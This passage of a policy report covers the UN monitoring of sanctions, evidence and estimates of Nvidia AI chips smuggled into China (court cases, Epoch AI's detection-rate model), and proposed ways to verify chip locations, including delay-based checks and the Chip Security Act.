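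The team can publish without asking Russia or China, and it does not need anyone to renew its mandate. But all its members are American allies, and Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that some Security Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a UN body. It suggests that the team admit more countries and explain its methods. A Chinese company can ignore the team much more easily than it could ignore the panel's letters, because ignoring the panel meant ignoring the Security Council.

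### Why some monitoring worked better

Access made the greatest difference in Iraq. Inspectors could trace the growth medium and the tubes to the places where Iraq used them, or claimed to, and ask for an explanation. In under four months they correctly determined what the tubes were for, which most analysts in Washington had misjudged despite having samples and a large budget.

Suppliers provided much of the evidence in all three cases, but their help was more useful when it was legally required. Under Resolution 1051, both the seller's government and Iraq had to report a sale, so a missing notice was itself a violation. Companies that give information to the IAEA voluntarily can stop at any time, and the agency cannot tell whether a lack of reports means a lack of purchase requests. Mandatory notification also depends on honest traders being willing to use the system. Iran's procurement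 channel had clear rules and approved most of the proposals it received, but banks and American sanctions kept legitimate sellers away.

None of these arrangements could survive a serious split among the Security Council's permanent members, and the wording of each mandate determined how quickly a split could end it. Resolution 1051 had no expiry date, so ending it would have taken a new vote, which any permanent member could have vetoed. The panels on North Korea and Iran needed regular renewal, so a single veto could close them. The Iran deal's negotiators designed snapback with vetoes in mind, but the panel it restored still needed the Council to renew its mandate.

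A permanent mandate would not have been enough either. The Iran sanctions committee has no expiry date, but Russia and China have still blocked its work because it makes decisions by consensus. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States was pushing for such a body in October 2026. If the new body follows the model used for North Korea, Russia and China will not be able to close it, but it will have no right to enter Iran or to demand sales records from Chinese companies.

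## How many AI chips have been diverted to China

Nobody outside China can demand to count the Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres, so researchers use court cases, news reports, trade records and Chinese tenders to estimate how many have been diverted. Publicly alleged cases up to the end of 2025 involve about 157,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which builds on those cases, estimates that smugglers had by then moved computing capacity equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China. Its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered.

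### The main cases

Very little of the alleged total has been proved in court.

| Case | Quantity | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | The company and its owner have pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro servers | About $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers | Owner indicted and arrested in October 2026 |
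| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Named in the Super Micro case, but not a defendant in it |

The Hao Global figure is the firmest. It comes from Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation that the US Justice Department made public in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. The department said they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Headline figures in smuggling cases often include goods that never arrived. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that, according to the plea agreement, are believed to have reached China. At $30,000 each, those would be worth about $53 million, a third of the department's figure.

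The Super Micro case is far larger. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro Computer, a Californian company. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of its founders, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors say the scheme began around 2024 and used a company in Southeast Asia to conceal the customers in China, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). Prosecutors also accuse the men of setting up dummy servers to fool inspectors.

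The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to the Southeast Asian company. Prosecutors specify only $510 million worth that went on to China, in April and May 2025. They infer that most of the rest followed, because the company had no capacity to store or use so many servers. That inference is reasonable, but the value of the diverted servers is still uncertain by hundreds of millions of dollars.

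Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant, and said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that some servers were diverted, but it does not establish Liaw's guilt or how many servers reached China.

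On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, to the indictment. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes Shao and Chang as fugitives and Liaw as awaiting trial. Prosecutors allege that Shao ordered servers through his own companies to hide that they were for Megaspeed and customers in China. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

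Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms, had already attracted suspicion because it imported more chips than Nvidia had catalogued at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed has described its business as legitimate and lawful.

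Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which summarises the December indictment and an Associated Press report, says that Super Micro stopped dealing with Megaspeed in about February 2025 because of compliance concerns. Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted him that Megaspeed was the real buyer. If this is true, Super Micro's check on Megaspeed worked, but one of the company's founders helped Megaspeed get around it.

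In the Earthmade case, authorities arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes a three-count indictment over more than $300 million of servers allegedly smuggled to China. Unlike the Hao Global figure, the $300 million figure comes only from the prosecution.

### Nvidia's statements

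Nvidia long played down the problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, and pointed out that one of its latest systems weighs nearly two tons. That December, after a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using smuggled chips, the company said that kind of smuggling was far-fetched but that it pursued any tip it received.

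The argument about weight was weak because a front company can order a two-ton machine and have it delivered as ordinary freight.

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. Even if so, customers that Nvidia trusted could still have diverted many chips. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed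 ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026).

Huang acknowledged that smuggling happens, which settles the question at least as far as Nvidia is concerned, but he gave no figure in his written statement.

### Chips in Chinese tenders and trade records

The American non-profit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the suppliers were companies without recognised credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

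C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. At the universities' price of about $30,000 a chip, a typical shipment would have been a single server with eight or nine chips, and the 50 shipments together would have contained about 450 chips.

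These two searches found about 500 chips, or 0.3% of the number in the publicly alleged cases. They are more useful as evidence of who receives the chips and by which routes. For example, a university's purchase record names the final user, which may be hard to identify from an indictment in New York.

In the third part of the study, C4ADS examined who owns Megaspeed and found a complicated structure whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. Such ties would not prove that any chip was diverted. But if Megaspeed turned out to be headquartered in China, it would have needed a licence even for chips that stayed in Malaysia.

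For *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, a larger search, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records on behalf of WireScreen, which maps Chinese businesses. He identified 374 companies involved in the purchases, including state-owned enterprises, shell companies and ordinary commercial suppliers. A100, H100, A800 and H800 chips kept appearing in procurement notices after each round of American controls, often on the military's own procurement websites. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not end the military's access. He also found that buyers increasingly used companies that sell computing as a service, which would let a military unit use a chip without appearing as its purchaser.

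A procurement notice shows that somebody wanted a chip, but it doesn't always show that the chip arrived, and it doesn't show when the chip entered China. Most of these models were sold there legally at some point before October 2023, so a chip in a 2024 tender may have come in legally and then changed hands. These problems could make the military's illegal purchases look larger than they were. The purchases could also look smaller, because Costello found that sellers often disguised American chips inside servers described as domestic, which a search for Nvidia's name will miss.

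### Why the visible cases are not a total

Each source covers only trade that leaves a particular kind of record. Prosecutors need evidence they can use in an American court, and they may investigate for more than a year before announcing anything. Tenders cover public institutions, but China's large private AI companies are probably much bigger buyers and don't have to publish what they buy. Trade data show a restricted chip only if somebody declared it under a recognisable name. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly mentioned in its documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

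Adding the figures from these sources together would not give a reliable total, because the same chip can appear in several of them. A server in the Super Micro indictment might also appear in a shipping record from Malaysia and a tender from a university in Beijing. Researchers can seldom tell, because few of these records give serial numbers.

To get from visible cases to a total, someone has to assume how much remains hidden.

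### Epoch AI's estimate from diversion cases

Chips vary greatly in speed, so Epoch AI expresses its estimate in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Like TPP, the measure ignores memory and is based on theoretical speed, here with 8-bit numbers. An A100 counts as about 0.3 of an H100, and Epoch AI's totals imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5.

Epoch AI compiled allegations from indictments and news investigations covering 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases that no court has resolved, Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000). The next largest case is about 10,000, and Hao Global's 1,776 chips are less than 1% of the total.

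Some of these allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers got there, and allows that none of the Megaspeed chips did. It then reduces the total, typically to 80% of its value, to account for inaccurate reporting.

Finally, it divides the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks has been detected. If investigators have found a quarter of the diverted chips, the true number is four times what they have found. Epoch AI puts the most likely share near 25%, with a 90% range from 10% to 80%. (A note to the same study gives the top of the range as 60%.)

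A rough calculation reproduces the result. Suppose that three quarters of the Super Micro servers reached China, along with half of the missing Megaspeed chips and everything in the smaller cases:

- Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000
- Smaller cases: 30,000
- Sum: 191,000
- After the discount for inaccurate reporting: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 150,000

The table shows how the total then changes with the detection rate.

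| Share of smuggling detected | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) | Of which undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 1,350,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI runs a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number, instead of choosing a single one, and looks at the spread of the results. Its median for the diversion side is about 530,000, with a 90% range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the rough calculation gives almost the same range, which shows how much depends on that assumption.

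The evidence for a detection rate of 25% is thin. Epoch AI based it partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that detection should be more common than in drug smuggling, because investigators who catch repeat offenders can find their earlier shipments. This is plausible for a company that keeps invoices. But the tax evasion estimate depends on authorities auditing people in their own country, and American investigators cannot audit a buyer in Shenzhen.

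The assumption can also be judged by the hidden trade it implies. At 25%, the 450,000 undetected H100-equivalents would equal about three more schemes as big as the entire Super Micro allegation, or hundreds the size of Hao Global's. Several huge schemes might be hard to conceal from Nvidia, which knows its direct customers, though the two now under suspicion apparently took a long time to find. Hundreds of small schemes would be easier to miss, and reporters who looked for sellers inside China found many small ones.

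### Epoch AI's estimate from resellers

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise openly and journalists can contact them. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops the following month and spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The Financial Times later reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips were smuggled into China between April and July 2025, when the United States was blocking sales of the H20. One seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for about $400 million of that.

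Epoch AI also estimates the number of diverted chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, it widens the range of sellers to between 20 and 200 and allows for much larger dealers during the months of the H20 ban.

The geometric means of the 2024 ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which gives 120,000 chips. Some buyers import chips themselves, without a reseller. Epoch AI's best guess is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through resellers, which raises the total to about 146,000 for the year. A few very large dealers could push it far higher. The ranges allow for reseller sales of anywhere from fewer than 8,000 chips (38 sellers with 200 each) to 1.8 million (150 sellers with 12,000 each).

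The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines this with the diversion result by taking a weighted average of random draws from each, with more weight on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000.

The combined median is nearer to the resale figure, despite that figure's lower weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging two such distributions tends to raise the median. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods make largely separate errors, and their evidence overlaps in places. For example, Super Micro servers were popular with the dealers in the Financial Times investigation, so some of that $1 billion may also be in the indictment.

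Epoch AI's claim that the total is almost certainly above 300,000 seems too confident, because its own diversion method allows for 180,000. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were in storage and only half of the Super Micro servers reached China, the known cases would fall to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The total would then exceed 300,000 only if investigators had detected less than a third of the trade. Still, a figure far below 100,000 would be hard to reconcile with both the indictment and the number of dealers.

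Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case as separate companies with separate suppliers. In the December 2026 indictment, however, prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants also obtained servers for Megaspeed. Epoch AI did not necessarily count chips twice, because servers ordered in another company's name would probably not appear among Megaspeed's recorded imports. But the two largest cases are less independent than they looked in April, so if the prosecution's account of one were discredited, the other would become more doubtful too.

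### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Washington think tank CNAS, and Aqib Zakaria made the other for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. The table shows both as Epoch AI presents them, in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses the CNAS estimate | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
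| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the two-year medians because the estimates are ranges, not single numbers.

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips for both years is only 23% higher than ChinaTalk's 378,000, but its figure in H100-equivalents is 47% higher. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67% in the CNAS estimate, which included more of the older A100s. For 2025, it assumed that about half were the newer B200s and B300s, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times investigation both support a large share of B200s, so Epoch AI's mix is probably more accurate.

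The three estimates share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and projected it forward. Epoch AI took its 2024 seller counts and most of its assumptions about sales per seller from CNAS. Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria also commented on Epoch AI's work. If CNAS misjudged the typical seller, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Only Epoch AI's diversion method is a mostly separate check, and its result depends on the guessed detection rate.

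All three also count only chips that physically entered China, so computing that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad comes on top.

### Smuggling in 2026

The three estimates stop at the end of 2025, and extrapolating from them to later years would be risky. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is three times its median for 2024, but part of that growth came from the H20 ban, which sent buyers to the black market. Licensed sales of the H200 should reduce demand for smuggled chips, but China has restricted H200 imports, and Chinese buyers have never been able to buy the B200 under licence. Prosecutors have broken up or exposed several large smuggling operations, and the licence requirement of November 2026 should make it harder to divert chips through Southeast Asia.

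A new prosecution does not by itself justify a higher estimate of the number of chips smuggled. The Earthmade servers would amount to about 17,000 H100-equivalents at the average price per H100-equivalent in the Super Micro case. If they reached China before the end of 2025, they may already be included in Epoch AI's allowance for undetected smuggling. In that case, the indictment raises the share of smuggling that has been detected but not the estimated total. The total should rise only if such cases keep appearing faster than expected at a detection rate of 25%.

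## Checking where AI chips are after delivery

Investigators usually reconstruct a chip diversion from shipping and payment records, months or years after the servers have gone. They could act sooner if they could check whether chips were still at the buyer's data centre. The traditional method is an end-use check, in which an official visits before or after shipment to confirm that the buyer and use are as declared. Location verification is a broader term for any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is.

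Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. BIS or accredited private auditors could carry out most of them. The effectiveness ratings below are the researchers' judgements, not test results.

| Check | Main cost | Access needed | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Staff time, which software could reduce | None | Low | Forged papers |
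| Site visit | Travel and trained inspectors | Entry to the data centre | High | Staged equipment |
| Remote video | Secure cameras and an auditor's time | Cameras inside the site | Medium | Staged or synthetic footage |
| Random return request | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | Removal of individual chips | High | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Reply delay | Under $1 million to develop, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | None | High | Blind until the chip is running and online |

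### Documents, visits and video

Suppose BIS licensed the Kuala Lumpur company's order for 40 servers with eight H200 chips each, and a year later it wants to know whether all 320 chips are still there.

The least intrusive check is to trace documents. An auditor picks some serial numbers at random and follows those chips from the manufacturer to the data centre, comparing the licence and invoice with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report. The trail often ends at a foreign reseller whose records American officials cannot easily obtain. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think the method works best for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. Even genuine documents cannot show whether the chips stayed at the data centre after delivery.

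Before a site visit, the company sends the inspectors a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will guide them. The inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against the list, photograph the equipment and report any discrepancies. This check requires a reliable list, which BIS often lacks. Its records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a customer in total, but not how many should be in a particular building today. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although data centres with a special standing authorisation must keep them and report twice a year.

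The dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers but did not work. Inspectors can guard against such fakes by checking that the equipment runs. A stronger test is to authenticate a chip using the secret cryptographic key stored inside it, which nobody can copy from a label. Visits take so much labour that Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for sites where another check has raised doubts.

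Inspecting by video costs less than visiting in person. An auditor can watch through fixed cameras, each placed in view of another so that tampering is visible, or direct an employee who carries a camera around the building. On a live tour, the auditor can check that the video is not a recording by asking the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Real-time video generation makes these precautions less reliable. A replica server would also probably be harder to spot on video than in person, because the auditor cannot touch it.

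### Asking for chips back

BIS could also choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips by courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would check the chips and return them. The short deadline would leave the owner little time to bring a chip back from China.

A few requests can expose a large diversion. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 1,000 of them. If BIS makes 20 requests about randomly chosen chips, the probability that the operator still has all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so BIS would catch the operator about 88% of the time. If the operator had sold only 100 chips, 20 requests would catch it about 18% of the time, and BIS would need about 230 requests to reach 90%. The same arithmetic applies when an inspector samples serial numbers on a visit.

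The disruption would be small because sites already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. BIS could also lend the owner spare chips while the originals were away.

The government would bear a heavier burden. BIS would need a register of who owns each chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

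### How reply time limits distance

Delay-based verification also uses the secret key inside an advanced AI chip. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a challenge, such as a fresh random number. The chip signs the challenge with its key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. The signature identifies the chip, and the fresh number stops anyone from reusing an old reply.

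The time limits the distance because light covers only about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal cannot have spent more than 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction:

distance ≤ 200 km per millisecond × 10 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The true distance is normally shorter, because cables do not run straight, and the chip and network equipment take time to respond. A reply to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can therefore rule out China, since even the island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. This holds even over a radio link, because radio signals travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, which raises the limit to about 1,500 kilometres.

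Using several landmarks can narrow the location further. Each measurement places the chip within a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. A slow reply narrows the location much less, because the chip may be nearby on a congested network. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements cannot rule that out. Honest owners would then need connections good enough to show that their chips are somewhere permitted.

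An owner could cheat by extracting the key and loading it onto a device that stays at the approved site and answers the challenges. The method therefore depends on keys that owners cannot read. An attacker could also break into a landmark and alter its clock, although using many landmarks makes this harder. A chip in a crate or warehouse cannot answer, so the method detects a diversion only well after it happens, when the chip fails to report from its declared site.

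### Why variation in honest replies weakens the limit

The verifier has to set a threshold, the longest reply time it will accept. Reply times vary even for chips that are where their owners say they are, because replies pass through the server's operating system, its network card and a series of internet routers, any of which may be busy. A strict threshold would therefore reject many of these chips, while a looser one can let a cheat with a faster connection hide that a chip is farther away than claimed.

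Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, calculate how much distance the slack can hide:

d = c × (T − T_min) ÷ 2

Here T is the threshold, T_min is the fastest honest reply and c is the speed of light in fibre. Each millisecond by which T exceeds T_min therefore allows a chip to be moved about 100 kilometres without detection. The researchers, from Texas A&M University, simulated two systems that send the challenge over a 5G mobile network. One was an ordinary 5G connection. The other was their own design, which puts a radio inside the chip's package and uses a private base station tuned for short, steady delays. They set each threshold to reject one honest reply in a thousand.

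- Their design: 2.60 milliseconds of slack, so 200 × 2.60 ÷ 2 = 260 km
- Ordinary 5G: 39.28 milliseconds of slack, so 200 × 39.28 ÷ 2 = 3,928 km

A location check with an uncertainty of 260 kilometres could show that a chip in Kuala Lumpur is outside China, but it couldn't do so for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. With an uncertainty of 3,900 kilometres, a chip in much of China could pass as one in Singapore.

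The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that every reply from a diverted chip is as fast as the fastest honest one. In simulations where diverted chips sent their replies through extra fibre to an approved site, the researchers' system rejected 27% of replies relayed over 150 kilometres and all of them from 300 kilometres. Checks using ordinary 5G rejected hardly any at 1,000 kilometres but all of them from 2,000, about half the distance the formula gives. At 100 kilometres, many individual replies passed, but a test that counted failures over 1,000 checks flagged all 20 relayed chips.

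All these results come from simulations of one chip on an otherwise idle network, and the researchers do not claim that the results hold for a real network. Their design also needs a new chip package and a private base station at every site, so it cannot find chips already sold.

The same work shows why verifiers should not punish a single failure severely. In its design, a chip can compute only while it holds a recent pass. In the researchers' tests, a harsher rule that permanently disabled a chip after one failed check disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks. The design instead uses short-lived passes, so an honest chip that fails once stops briefly and resumes after its next successful check.

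Existing chips would have to rely on the ordinary internet. Avellar and Grunewald rate that version as highly effective, meaning that even a state-backed buyer would struggle to evade it. This seems generous, since they also describe how a buyer could use private fibre to make a chip seem closer than it is. The rating is easier to defend for ordinary smugglers, because a dealer who sells servers into China can forge a label once but would have to keep a private cable running for as long as the chips were in use.

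### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that could do part of this. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centres keep their chips running, and has since released it as Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, the operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends information about the chips to Nvidia's cloud, where a dashboard displays them by site and warns of faults. Converge Digest reports that the service is free, the agent's code is public, and the agent cannot change the server's settings.

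According to daily.dev, the software can also verify cryptographically that a chip is genuine and intact on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Nvidia told Wccftech that its location technology indicates the country where a chip is operating. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the technology estimates the country from delays in communication with Nvidia's own servers.

A valid signed reply is good evidence that a particular chip is running, and its timing can narrow down where the chip is. A missing reply is much harder to interpret. As Rajaraman and colleagues point out, the operator controls the agent and can remove it. The operator could also choose not to install the agent on servers it plans to sell. If no reply arrives, Nvidia cannot tell a diverted chip from one that is in storage, under repair or owned by a customer who declined the service.

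The software would be far more useful if customers had to enrol every chip and explain each one that stopped reporting. Nvidia could then ask about specific serial numbers, instead of an unexplained gap like the 50,000 chips in the Megaspeed case. Nvidia seems to be moving towards such a requirement. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that the company will make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. Huang testified to senators in December that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

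### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks a legal requirement, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that are exported or change hands abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip.

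The mechanism need not be inside the chip, despite its name. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, statements by companies and location signals from the chips as possible methods. The law's effect would depend heavily on which of these the Commerce Department chose. Regular signals from every running chip would give officials evidence they have never had, while a signed statement from the buyer would add little to the paperwork exporters already collect.

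The committee's text describes the inspections as "periodic". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording does not require surprise visits, so an operator who knows the date could remove evidence first. The objection is sound, although the Commerce Department could still order unannounced inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, also considers the deadlines too long and notes that the original bill had shorter ones.

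Supporters attached the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill's text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) names the Act as one of three chip-export measures in the bill. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote, so the Act was not yet law.

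### Arguments over mandatory tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could implement the requirements. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Still, basic feasibility is no longer much in doubt, because Avellar and Grunewald note that a rudimentary version already works on the H100, and Nvidia has developed its own location software. The objection that the requirements are untested is stronger, since O'Gara and colleagues say it is still unclear how to limit false alarms and whether the method would work for millions of chips.

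Security is a harder problem. Some data centres keep their most sensitive systems off the internet, so chips there cannot respond to a landmark server. Those sites would need inspections or requests to send chips back. Foreign customers may also fear that an American company could control a chip that reports to it. Nvidia says its software contains no kill switch, and publishing the agent's code lets customers check what it does. That reassurance does not cover designs such as 5G CATS, which stop a chip from computing when it fails its checks. Such a design would deter smugglers more, but a foreign government might reasonably refuse to run important services on chips that use it.

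How much privacy customers lose depends on what the chip sends. Fleet Intelligence collects data on how heavily customers use their chips, which some may regard as a trade secret. A location check needs only a signed reply and its timing, and could reveal as little as the chip's general area. A law could therefore require location checks without requiring usage data. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use poorly designed mechanisms for wider surveillance, so limits on who sees the data would matter as much as the technical design.

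Opponents also fear that tracking would reduce American companies' exports. Three firms that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which relays an NBC report. The firms acknowledged in their letter that they would profit from the law.

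Their argument has nonetheless become more plausible since November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for many chip sales to Malaysia and four other countries. Customers there who can show where their chips are give officials a reason to approve their next order. Tracking could then replace some restrictions instead of adding to them, but only if BIS makes licences easier to get for customers who track their chips.

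China objects to the whole package of chip measures. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its criticism in July, when lawmakers moved to put the three measures into the defence bill.

### Using the same checks in AI agreements

Governments may one day agree to limit AI development, for example by banning training runs above a certain size. Each would want evidence that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that the first step would be to find the chips.

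Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to check where AI chips are after delivery. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This could start immediately, but governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive buildings. Alternatively, chips could report their own locations, which would require less access but better protection for their cryptographic keys. In either case, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few factories make the chips, while a developer can spread a training run over many small sites.

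An AI agreement between states would face stronger opponents than export controls usually do. A smuggler in Malaysia has to hide from both Malaysian and American authorities, whereas a government that breaks the agreement controls its own police and telephone networks and can give its best laboratories years to extract a key from a chip.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed to verify a treaty, such as meters that count a chip's computations, were the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari also argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterwards. The IAEA applies a similar standard to nuclear material, using seals on containers so that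 a state that opens one cannot easily hide it.

In some ways chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium often exist as powders, liquids or gases, which inspectors have to weigh and sample, with some error each time. Chips are separate objects, each with its own keys, so inspectors could in principle account for every one.

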